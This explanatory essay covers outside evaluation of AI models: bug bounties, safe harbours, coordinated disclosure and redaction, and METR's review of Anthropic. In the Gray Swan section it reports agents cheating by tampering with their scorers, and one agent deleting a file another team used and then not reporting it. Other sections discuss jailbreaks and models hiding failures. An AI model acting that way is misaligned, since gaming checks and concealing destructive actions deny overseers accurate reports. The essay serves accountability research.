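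| OpenAI's 2025 biology bug bounty for GPT-5 | Specialists whom OpenAI vets or invites | Up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak | An NDA covers prompts, outputs, findings and communications |

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI commissions work from its red-teaming network and can choose which members work on each project. According to CyberScoop, some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. When OpenAI announced the network in 2023, it told applicants that membership wouldn't restrict their own research, but that projects were often subject to non-disclosure agreements.

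Credits leave a researcher more freedom, but they give her only the access a paying customer already has. They don't include access to hidden reasoning or unreleased models, or permission to bypass safeguards. They do help when cost is the obstacle, since a study that needs a million model responses can be too expensive for a university department.

A bug bounty pays people who find flaws. Participants in OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty had to find a single prompt that made the model answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI had an excellent reason to keep a winning prompt secret. It is harder to see why the participants' NDA also had to cover a finding that somebody had won, and how much effort it took. The public could use that information to judge how strong the safeguards were, and it wouldn't help anyone defeat them.

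Bounty participants therefore have permission to attack the model but may not discuss the results. Someone who finds the same jailbreak independently is free to discuss it, though she risks losing her account. Google's terms allow adversarial prompting within its testing programmes, but when the company launched a bug bounty for AI products in October 2025, it excluded ordinary jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the products' feedback buttons.

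All of this falls far short of the employee-like access that Anthropic gives METR. Only a handful of organisations will ever get that much access, and most people who study AI models work elsewhere.

### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its system in good faith and within stated rules. For AI models, the idea goes back to a proposal by Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, who had run into these problems in their own research. They asked the major developers to make two commitments:

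- **A legal safe harbour:** the company won't sue someone for good-faith research.
- **A technical safe harbour:** the company won't suspend her account for it.

A researcher needs both the legal and the technical promise. If she has only the legal promise, the company can still end her project by closing her account. The technical promise alone would let her finish the project, but the company could still threaten her with legal action afterwards.

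The Knight Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a summary of the proposal, explains that under this promise researchers must protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business. In return, the company must protect their research even when it "exposes a company to criticism". This condition is essential because companies have little reason to punish favourable research.

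According to *Position*, access programmes aren't enough because they admit too narrow a range of people, receive too little funding and aren't independent of the companies. In an October 2024 talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that "less elite" researchers fear for their accounts and their chances of a job at the companies they test. A safe harbour can do little about the second fear, because companies don't have to tell job applicants why they were rejected.

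Companies were slow to respond. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case for safe harbours to the US government, noting that Congress encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. A month later, a paper by 34 authors, summarised by Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, called for both safe harbours and standard ways to report flaws.

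The most concrete result so far came in January 2026, when HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made statement that companies can adopt. An adopter promises to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised
- refrain from legal action
- grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service
- support the researcher if a third party makes a claim over the authorised research

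The word "authorised" matters because the hacking law depends on authorisation, so a company that has given it in advance can hardly complain of unauthorised access later. The exemption from the terms is the closest thing to a technical safe harbour. It removes the usual ground for a ban, but HackerOne's announcement does not include an explicit promise to keep accounts open, and the word "limited" leaves the exemption's scope open to dispute.

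The safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopter owns or controls. If a hospital adopts it for a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model, the hospital can authorise tests of the chatbot but can't waive OpenAI's terms. The hospital's promise to support the researcher if OpenAI objects is useful, but it doesn't prevent OpenAI from banning her.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for the company's customers, adds that adopting the statement doesn't change which systems a testing programme covers. It also shows that new programmes get the older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Those that do get a badge on their HackerOne page.

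HackerOne named no adopters when it launched its AI safe harbour. Its announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, but a customer hasn't necessarily adopted the safe harbour. CyberScoop described OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping tighter control of their own research programmes, and neither company replied to its request for comment. A researcher should therefore look for the badge before testing.

In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks to coordinate the timing. But the policy defines good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, using no more than the minimum needed to prove it. That definition suits someone who has found a security flaw in a login page, but a researcher who wants to know how often a model lies needs hundreds of runs and may not find a vulnerability to report.

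### Could an attacker claim good faith?

A company might reasonably object that criminals would abuse a safe harbour. Someone it caught extracting instructions for a nerve agent could claim to be a researcher, and the company would have limited its own ability to act against them.

The objection that safe harbour would protect real attackers is weak where lawsuits are concerned. A court looks at whether the person stayed within the rules, harmed anybody, reported what she found, or asked for money to keep quiet. HackerOne's safe harbour excludes bad-faith conduct, such as extortion. A company's promise not to sue doesn't bind the police, so a real attacker gains very little from it.

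Account bans are harder because the company has to decide while the requests are still coming in. A researcher and a terrorist can send the same jailbreak, and if the company waits to learn which of them sent it, the sender may already have used the answer to cause harm.

How reliably a company can identify genuine researchers depends heavily on who vouches for them. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 accounts trip a company's filters and 100 of them belong to genuine researchers. If people can claim to be researchers by ticking a box, and all 100 researchers and 10% of the other account holders do so, only about 9% of the 1,090 claims are true. If a university must confirm each claim, and it confirms all 100 researchers and only 10 impostors, about 91% of the confirmed claims are true. Longpre and colleagues suggested a similar system, in which trusted outside bodies would choose researchers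 and people who lost their accounts could use an independent appeals process.

Vetting brings back some of the favouritism that the proposal was meant to fix, because an independent artist like Southen has no university to vouch for him. A company could reduce the problem by requiring vetting only for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, and protecting everybody who tests for lying, bias or copyright infringement. For the dangerous subjects, it could suspend an account before reviewing the case, provided that the review took place within days.

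Someone also has to settle disagreements about whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne holds that a company shouldn't decide this alone or withdraw its protection afterwards, and that if the two sides can't agree, they should look to best practices in security research. This is sound advice, but it leaves open who makes the decision, and best practices for testing a model's honesty are still being developed.

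### Gray Swan's public comparison

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan showed how much an outsider can publish about released models with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which started with 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, and reports on 78 models. One benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

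Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A buyer could hardly have made this comparison from system cards, because each developer chooses its own tests.

The gap between the top and bottom of the list is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Outsiders also can't fully repeat the tests. Gray Swan publishes the scores for free but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident. This is sensible, but readers have to trust Gray Swan about whether a scenario was fair.

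They should also know how Gray Swan makes its money. Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A company that ranks its possible customers has some reason to be lenient with them. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, which would make favouritism harder because it couldn't leave out a customer's bad score.

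An ordinary customer could copy the cheating benchmark without breaking the usual terms of service, since it requires no jailbreak. Copying the benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse could break those terms, because these benchmarks consist of attempts to defeat safeguards. Gray Swan also collects attacks through public competitions. In the competition that ended on November 27, a total of 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Contestants attack the models through Gray Swan's site, so they don't put their own accounts at risk. A company that has developers as customers can presumably arrange this more easily than a graduate student can.

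Even Gray Swan can see only what a customer could. It can report that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most runs, but not whether Google's internal evaluations found the same thing before release.

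## Coordinated disclosure, borrowed from software security

A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's AI model has to decide whom to tell first. If she posts it online, attackers may use it before the developer can react, but if she tells only the developer, it may stay secret for years. People who look for flaws in ordinary software have faced this choice for decades, and most have settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker first and the public after a fix or a deadline. Until then, those who know of the flaw agree to keep it from the public, a period called the embargo.

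AI companies now play both parts. They receive reports about their own products, and their models find thousands of flaws in other people's software.

### From private report to public notice

Anthropic has published rules for both parts. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers security reports it receives, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers those it sends. Together they show the usual steps:

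1. **Private report.** The finder sends the maker a description of the vulnerability (a flaw that weakens security), the steps to reproduce it and, ideally, a suggested fix.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The maker confirms that the report has arrived. Anthropic promises to do so within three business days. When Anthropic is the finder and hears nothing for 15 days, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
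3. **Fix.** The maker checks the flaw, then writes and tests a patch, which is a correction that users can install.
4. **Deadline.** If no patch appears, the finder publishes anyway. For reports sent from January 2027, Anthropic will normally allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, plus 14 on request if the maker is making progress. It allows seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.
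5. **Public notice.** The maker releases the patch with an advisory that tells users what to install. Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before it publishes the full technical details.

### Why finders set deadlines

The oldest alternative is non-disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker and waits. Makers often ignored such reports, since a flaw nobody knew about did them no harm. In the 1990s, frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure and published everything at once on mailing lists. This embarrassed makers into action and let users protect themselves immediately, but gave attackers instructions before a patch existed.

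A deadline gives the maker time to fix a flaw before it is made public, without letting the maker wait forever. The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for software flaws, adopted 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, later made 90 days the best-known figure. Both numbers are rough guesses at how long a competent maker needs. There is decent evidence that disclosure speeds up patching. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that it raised a maker's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times.

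The right length for an embargo depends largely on how soon somebody else will find the same flaw. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of finding it in any month. The risk that they find it during a 90-day embargo is then about 6%. If better AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the 90-day risk rises to 49%, and cutting the embargo to 30 days reduces it to 20%.

These numbers are invented, but both companies give this reason for shortening their deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different finders are discovering the same flaws more often.

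The companies disagree about whether to keep a flaw's details secret after releasing a patch. Project Zero used to hold back details for up to 30 days while users installed the patch. Silvanovich now thinks this gives users a false sense of safety, because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic still waits, though it has cut the period from 45 days to 30. Silvanovich has the better argument about skilled attackers, but the wait may still slow down less skilled ones.

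Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users to unpatched flaws, and that companies unable to meet it might stop trying. They also feared having to fix flaws that had a deadline before more serious ones that didn't. Google is phasing in the change partly for these reasons.

### The PHP flaws, day by day

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, one of which let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, gives most of the dates for that flaw:

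- **August 27:** A private advisory opens, with credit to four reporters.
- **September 25:** Developers propose a fix, which eventually touches 390 files.
- **October 17:** Attackers make their first attempts, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
- **October 18:** Developers complete the fix.
- **October 20:** An anonymous post and a screenshot of an attack tool spread online. The security company watchTowr confirms that the flaws are real, while noting that everyone was supposed to wait until Thursday, October 22.
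- **October 21:** PHP publishes the patches a day early.

The process took 55 days. That would fall within Project Zero's coming 60-day limit but exceed Anthropic's new 30-day limit, even with the 14-day extension. Anthropic allows exceptions for unusually complex fixes, and a change to 390 files would presumably qualify.

The embargo broke when the patch was nearly ready, which limited the damage. A leak in early September would have left users exposed for weeks. Chainguard, a software supplier, had also shipped the fixes before the embargo ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, pointed to reports of attacks, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. Whoever is right, each company in an embargo has a reason to ship fixes before the others, because it has its own customers to protect.

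The leak also spread bad advice. Daubois found that the warnings were right about the severity, but the emergency setting people recommended most often was meant for the other flaw. None of the write-ups he read mentioned the official stopgap.

The extent of the harm is less clear. Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly after PHP released the patches, but that doesn't necessarily mean many attacks succeeded. Irei (2026) was still asking in December, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, whether the profession had overreacted. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years. If so, the 55 days were short compared with the time the maintainers had known of it without a deadline.

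The PHP case suggests that embargoes on AI findings could also leak when many organisations share them. It offers little evidence about how fast a developer could correct a model's behaviour, because PHP's developers had code to change and could tell when they had changed it. The PHP leak was dangerous because attackers could use the flaw, whereas a leaked finding that a model hides its failures would be much less useful to them.

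### Anthropic's backlog

The second strain on the system is volume. Under Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to find software flaws. It also reports flaws that Claude finds in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and lists them in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a breakdown by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck:

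| Status in the ledger, November 2, 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Maintainers appear to have fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result "a staggering failure".

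That is too harsh, because on the same day Anthropic counted 629 patched flaws on its dashboard, or 12% of reports. The ledger seems to lag behind, since its count of fixes rose only from 202 to 217 between September and November, while the dashboard's rose from 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629. VulnCheck also takes the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) likewise concludes that some of the criticism is valid and some rests on a misreading of the figures.

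Even 12% is low, partly because people have to check what the models find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The company has sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an independent check, which leaves the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had assessed 25 reports from Anthropic by early November. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor.

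The backlog has also weakened the deadline. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed 90 days without publication, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. A deadline that the finder doesn't enforce puts little pressure on anyone, but publishing many unpatched flaws at once would hurt the software's users.

Developers could face a similar backlog if they start receiving thousands of transcripts of odd model behaviour from automated tests. They would have less excuse for delay than unpaid volunteers do, but we can't infer from the ledger how many of those behaviours they could fix.

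One feature of the ledger would suit AI research well. Before Anthropic reveals a flaw, it publishes a hash of the report, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can work out the report from the code, but any later change to the text would produce a different code. A researcher could publish a hash of her transcripts on the day she contacts a developer and later prove what she had on that date, though not that she had interpreted the transcripts correctly.

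### When there is no complete fix

Suppose an outside researcher finds hidden failures in 3 of 100 runs of a released model. The developer can retrain the model or add a monitor, but may never be able to show that the behaviour is gone. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't recall their copies.

The deadline therefore can't depend on a fix, because the developer could work on one forever. Project Zero has just adopted a suitable rule. It will still track whether makers have fixed a flaw, but this will no longer affect when it publishes. The researcher could likewise publish on a set date and describe what the developer had done by then.

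Important customers should also get a confidential warning before the public disclosure date. A hospital that uses the model, for example, could then add human checks while the developer looks for a fix.

If the developer retrains the model, it too has to show that its claim holds, in this case that the retraining worked. A model that still hid 1% of its failures would have a 37% chance of showing no hidden failures in 100 runs. It would take about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

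### When the flaw appears only in some runs

A software maker can usually reproduce a flaw on the first try from a good security report, but a model may fail the same test only some of the time. If a model fails 3% of the time, a developer that repeats the researcher's test 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing no failures, and may close the report as a result. The developer would need 99 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

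The researcher should send the number of runs, the settings and all the transcripts, including the unremarkable ones, because one dramatic transcript proves only that the behaviour is possible. She also has to identify the exact model, since one name can cover several versions, modes and products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only a model's name in a standard format.

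The disclosure deadline should be counted from the day the developer receives a complete report. If it were counted from the day the developer reproduced the behaviour, a careless test could postpone publication indefinitely. Repeating a test a hundred times rarely takes long, so randomness in the model's outputs doesn't justify a longer deadline on its own. If the developer and the researcher still get different results, the researcher needs to be able to send the report to a third party, such as a government institute, that can run the same version of the model and determine who is right.

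### When many developers have the same flaw

Some prompts that defeat one model's safeguards also defeat its competitors'. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with rivals, even when the rivals' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Under Anthropic's policy, the finder should send a separate report to every affected company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

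A neutral coordinator is the better recipient, since it can reach companies the researcher has never heard of and set one date for all of them. If each developer chose its own date, the first to publish would expose the rest. The common deadline should be fairly short, because every additional recipient might leak. With 12 recipients and a 2% chance of a leak from each, the chance of at least one leak is about 22%.

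The researcher should list the models she tested, with results for each. She can't be expected to prove that every model has the flaw, so the coordinator can ask other developers to check their own models.

### When it is a tendency, not a security hole

A model may hide its failures even when nobody is attacking it. This weakens the case for an embargo, which protects users by keeping criminals from learning about a flaw they could exploit. Here secrecy mostly keeps customers relying on reports they shouldn't trust. A week or two for the developer to correct errors and warn customers would often be enough. A longer embargo makes sense if the finding would help someone cause harm, and the researcher may then have to withhold some details even after it ends.

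The security team may be the wrong recipient. Anthropic's security policy excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with the content of their answers. It directs reports about safety and jailbreaks to a separate email address but promises no timetable for them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 39% of AI vendors dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive them, and that another 44% had disclosure policies that didn't discuss AI. Vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most real incidents involved unsafe content. If the developer doesn't respond, telling customers and regulators is a sensible next step.

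The researcher also has to show that the behaviour is a flaw. Few software makers would defend a bug that lets strangers take over a server, but an AI developer can reply that its model misunderstood the task. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, which leaves a lot of room to disagree about what the implicit policies are. Her case is strongest if the developer has publicly promised honest reporting and the transcripts show that the model had registered the failure before it claimed success.

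### When the finding is a ranking

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a benchmark comparing several models differs from a report of a single defect because it makes public claims about how each system performs. A mistaken ranking can do more harm than a mistaken bug report, which wastes one maker's time, because it can also send customers to a less safe competitor.

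MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested eight models that anyone can download. It had no patch to wait for, so it treated publication as irreversible and first circulated preliminary results to its working group and outside experts. It published an overall grade for each model but didn't break the results down by type of harm. It wants the breakdown to include margins of error, but it can't yet calculate them properly because it started from only 24 prompts per type and its automated grader makes too many mistakes.

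An ordinary embargo ends, but the test prompts in a benchmark such as Gray Swan's may have to stay secret for as long as the benchmark is in use, so that developers can't train on them. Maple and colleagues let authorised auditors examine the withheld evidence under controlled conditions and check the ranking. Ordinary readers still have to trust it.

### A form, a programme and a clearing house

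The most developed plan for adapting the practice to AI is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), the 34-author paper that also called for safe harbours for good-faith testers. Longpre and Appel, who co-wrote the paper, set out its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report that identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy the flaw breaches. For flaws in a model's outputs, the proposal recommends adding statistics on how often the bad output appears. A report on the 3 hidden failures would thus include the other 97 runs.

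Each developer would run a disclosure programme with published rules, a way to report anonymously and a channel for discussing fixes. It would accept reports of safety problems as well as security holes, and might pay bounties for both. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, including app makers, hosting services and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set the public disclosure date and handle requests for more time. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* likens the centre to a public clearing house of known flaws.

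Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and have now built FLARE-AI, a free reporting system. Its form requires only six fields but allows up to 30, and reporters can then download the report or choose who should receive it. Existing forms had ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems surveyed allowed anonymous reports.

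The delivery network is less advanced. When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it. Its designers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports itself.

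The nearest thing to the proposed centre is the CERT Coordination Center, an old institution. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT, whose experts will review them and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This should work well for a security hole in a dozen products, but it may work less well for a model that hides its failures, because CERT's form is for vulnerabilities and its staff would have to decide whether dishonesty counts as one. If they decline the case, the researcher has to set the disclosure deadline herself and persuade the developer to respect it.

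## What may be withheld: dangerous details and commercial secrets

A disclosure deadline sets when a finding becomes public, but not how much of it does. Some details stay dangerous long after any deadline, and a company will want to keep others secret because they are worth money. Companies often give both reasons at once, and a reader who can't see the missing passage can't tell which is true.

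### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*, and defined it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A recipe for a nerve agent is one example.

Bostrom's definition of "information hazard" is very broad. His types include "intellectual property hazards", in which a firm loses its secrets to competitors, and even "embarrassment hazards". Almost anything a company would rather not publish fits the definition, so the label alone can't justify a redaction. When judging redactions, it is better to reserve the term for information that could help cause serious harm to people outside the company.

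The other reasons for secrecy can be distinguished by whom disclosure harms. Publishing a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon harms strangers. Revealing a training method costs the company money and helps its rivals. Releasing a transcript that contains a customer's medical questions harms the customer, though the company can often prevent this by deleting identifying details. Releasing a document that shows managers ignored a warning harms only the company's reputation, and the public benefits from knowing.

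Embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, and companies rarely admit to it. One way to detect it is to check whether the company publishes similar facts that flatter it. For example, a developer that publishes its monitor's results only for months when the monitor performed well can hardly claim that the other months' results are a trade secret.

Bostrom also describes "attention hazards", in which pointing out a danger shows people where to look. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. So even a vague announcement isn't always safe. But newspapers now write about AI misuse every week, and one more general warning is unlikely to give anybody the idea of misusing AI.

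### Details that are both dangerous and valuable

Many details fall under several of these reasons. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what developers may want to keep private and why. For example, a leak of the design of a model's safeguards could help people get around them, damage the company's reputation, and give competitors something valuable, since better safeguards make a model easier to release.

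A training method could be very useful to a rival developer that takes fewer precautions, though it is of little use to a terrorist, who has no data centre. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival given three months' worth of improvements would need about 23% less computing power to build an equally capable model. If the rival is reckless, both the public and the company's shareholders have a reason to want the method kept secret.

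A developer may be right to keep a method secret from a less careful rival, but every developer can make this argument about all the others. The argument holds only if the rival is in fact less careful and wouldn't soon have found the method anyway. A company is badly placed to judge how careful it is itself, and outsiders who don't know what the method is can't judge whether a rival would soon have found it.

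Disclosures that help a rival can also help the public. Cotra points out that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing it privately is socially and legally difficult. Staff at AI companies read other companies' system cards and risk reports to learn how those companies monitor their models, but usually find too little detail to copy. A rule that let companies withhold anything useful to a rival would leave these documents with even less detail.

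Secrecy can also hurt the company that practises it. After Claude Mythos Preview proved much more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, quotes the company's admission that it was "least able to substantiate publicly" its most direct evidence, because the details were "research-sensitive". Anthropic was withholding evidence for its own reassuring claim, which suggests that the commercial motive was real, but readers still had to take the claim on trust.

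### Six degrees of detail

Disclosure can usually be partial. The invented test in which an unreleased model hid its failures in 3 of 100 runs can be compared with another invented finding, a jailbreak that gets a released model to answer forbidden questions about pathogens in 3 of 100 tries.

| Detail | What the public gains | Use to a misuser: hidden failures | Use to a misuser: jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
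| That the finding exists | A reason to ask questions | Almost none | Encouragement to look for the prompt |
| How severe it is | A sense of whether to worry | Almost none | A sign of whether the answers are worth having |
| How often it occurs | A figure to compare across models and over time | Almost none | A sign of how long to keep trying |
| Sample outputs | Evidence of whether the model hid its failure or just made a mistake | Little, if the tasks were harmless | Possibly the dangerous instructions themselves |
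| Test prompts | The means to repeat the test | Little, though developers could train on them | The attack itself |
| The method behind it | An explanation, and a hint as to which other models are affected | Conceivably, a way to train a deceptive model on purpose | A way to find more such prompts |

The public gains something at every step in both cases, but the danger rises much faster for the jailbreak. Even its success rate has some value to an attacker. A prompt that works 3% of the time has a 74% chance of failing ten times in a row, and an attacker who sees this may give up. An attacker who knows the success rate will carry on, and will need about 33 attempts on average.

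A developer should therefore publish that the jailbreak exists, how good the answers were, and perhaps a rough success rate, and show the rest only to people who can keep it secret. For the hidden failures, a developer has little safety reason to withhold anything before the last row. It may have commercial reasons to withhold the training method, but it can't honestly claim that doing so protects against terrorists.

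### A dangerous capability without a recipe

A recent government report disclosed about the right amount of detail. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, describes how two OpenAI models broke into the hardest practice network the institute had built. The network had stronger security than the one Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

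Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. With 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence, which would still be alarming.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These caveats gave attackers nothing useful, and they matter as much as the result because without them readers might have concluded that any customer could use the public version to attack a real company.

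These facts contain no instructions for breaking into a network, but defenders can still use them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. A hospital can act on that advice without knowing which flaws the model exploited.

The institute was right to publish, although criminals learned that such a model would be very valuable without its safeguards, and roughly what an attack would cost. This attention hazard was modest, since capable criminals were surely already trying to get one.

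### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An instructive dispute about commercial secrets concerns METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

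METR called its access unprecedented, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). The access included forecasts of a future model's metrics. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked to try the unreleased models itself nor got to, as Brinsa notes.

On November 5, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. The benchmark figures come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score.

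| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Benchmark index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well |
| Benchmark index with all developers' models | 1.4 times | Anthropic's older scores may be too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks |

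The range in the third row shows why the redactions matter so much. At 1.1 times the old speed, a year brings about 13 months' worth of earlier progress, which is only a small change, while at 2.9 times it brings nearly three years' worth. A reader who had only the benchmarks could defend either figure. METR had more evidence, but Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence.

Readers did see some of the weakest evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also don't measure how much faster research progresses overall, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

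According to Mowshowitz, the redacted parts included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration from continuing. He reports that METR had observed none that would. This may be the most important conclusion for a legislator, since a doubling that soon levels off is much less worrying than a self-reinforcing one, but outsiders can hardly check it.

Readers have METR's table of what it could and couldn't discuss but must still rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as it acknowledged in a passage Brinsa quotes.

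Even so, the bare conclusion was useful. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the best-informed outside researchers, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The unreleased models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then went on as before, which someone who looked only at released models could still argue. Readers accepted the conclusion largely because METR has a good reputation, which a less established evaluator couldn't count on.

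Anthropic's stated reason, that the evidence could help other developers go faster, is believable. An account of which research tasks AI speeds up most, and how, would help a competitor decide where to spend its money. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, made much the same argument on X, and admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The reason also suits Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. Keeping research methods from rivals protects the share price and may slow the AI race a little. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence Anthropic would have withheld only to slow the race.

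### Public and private estimates

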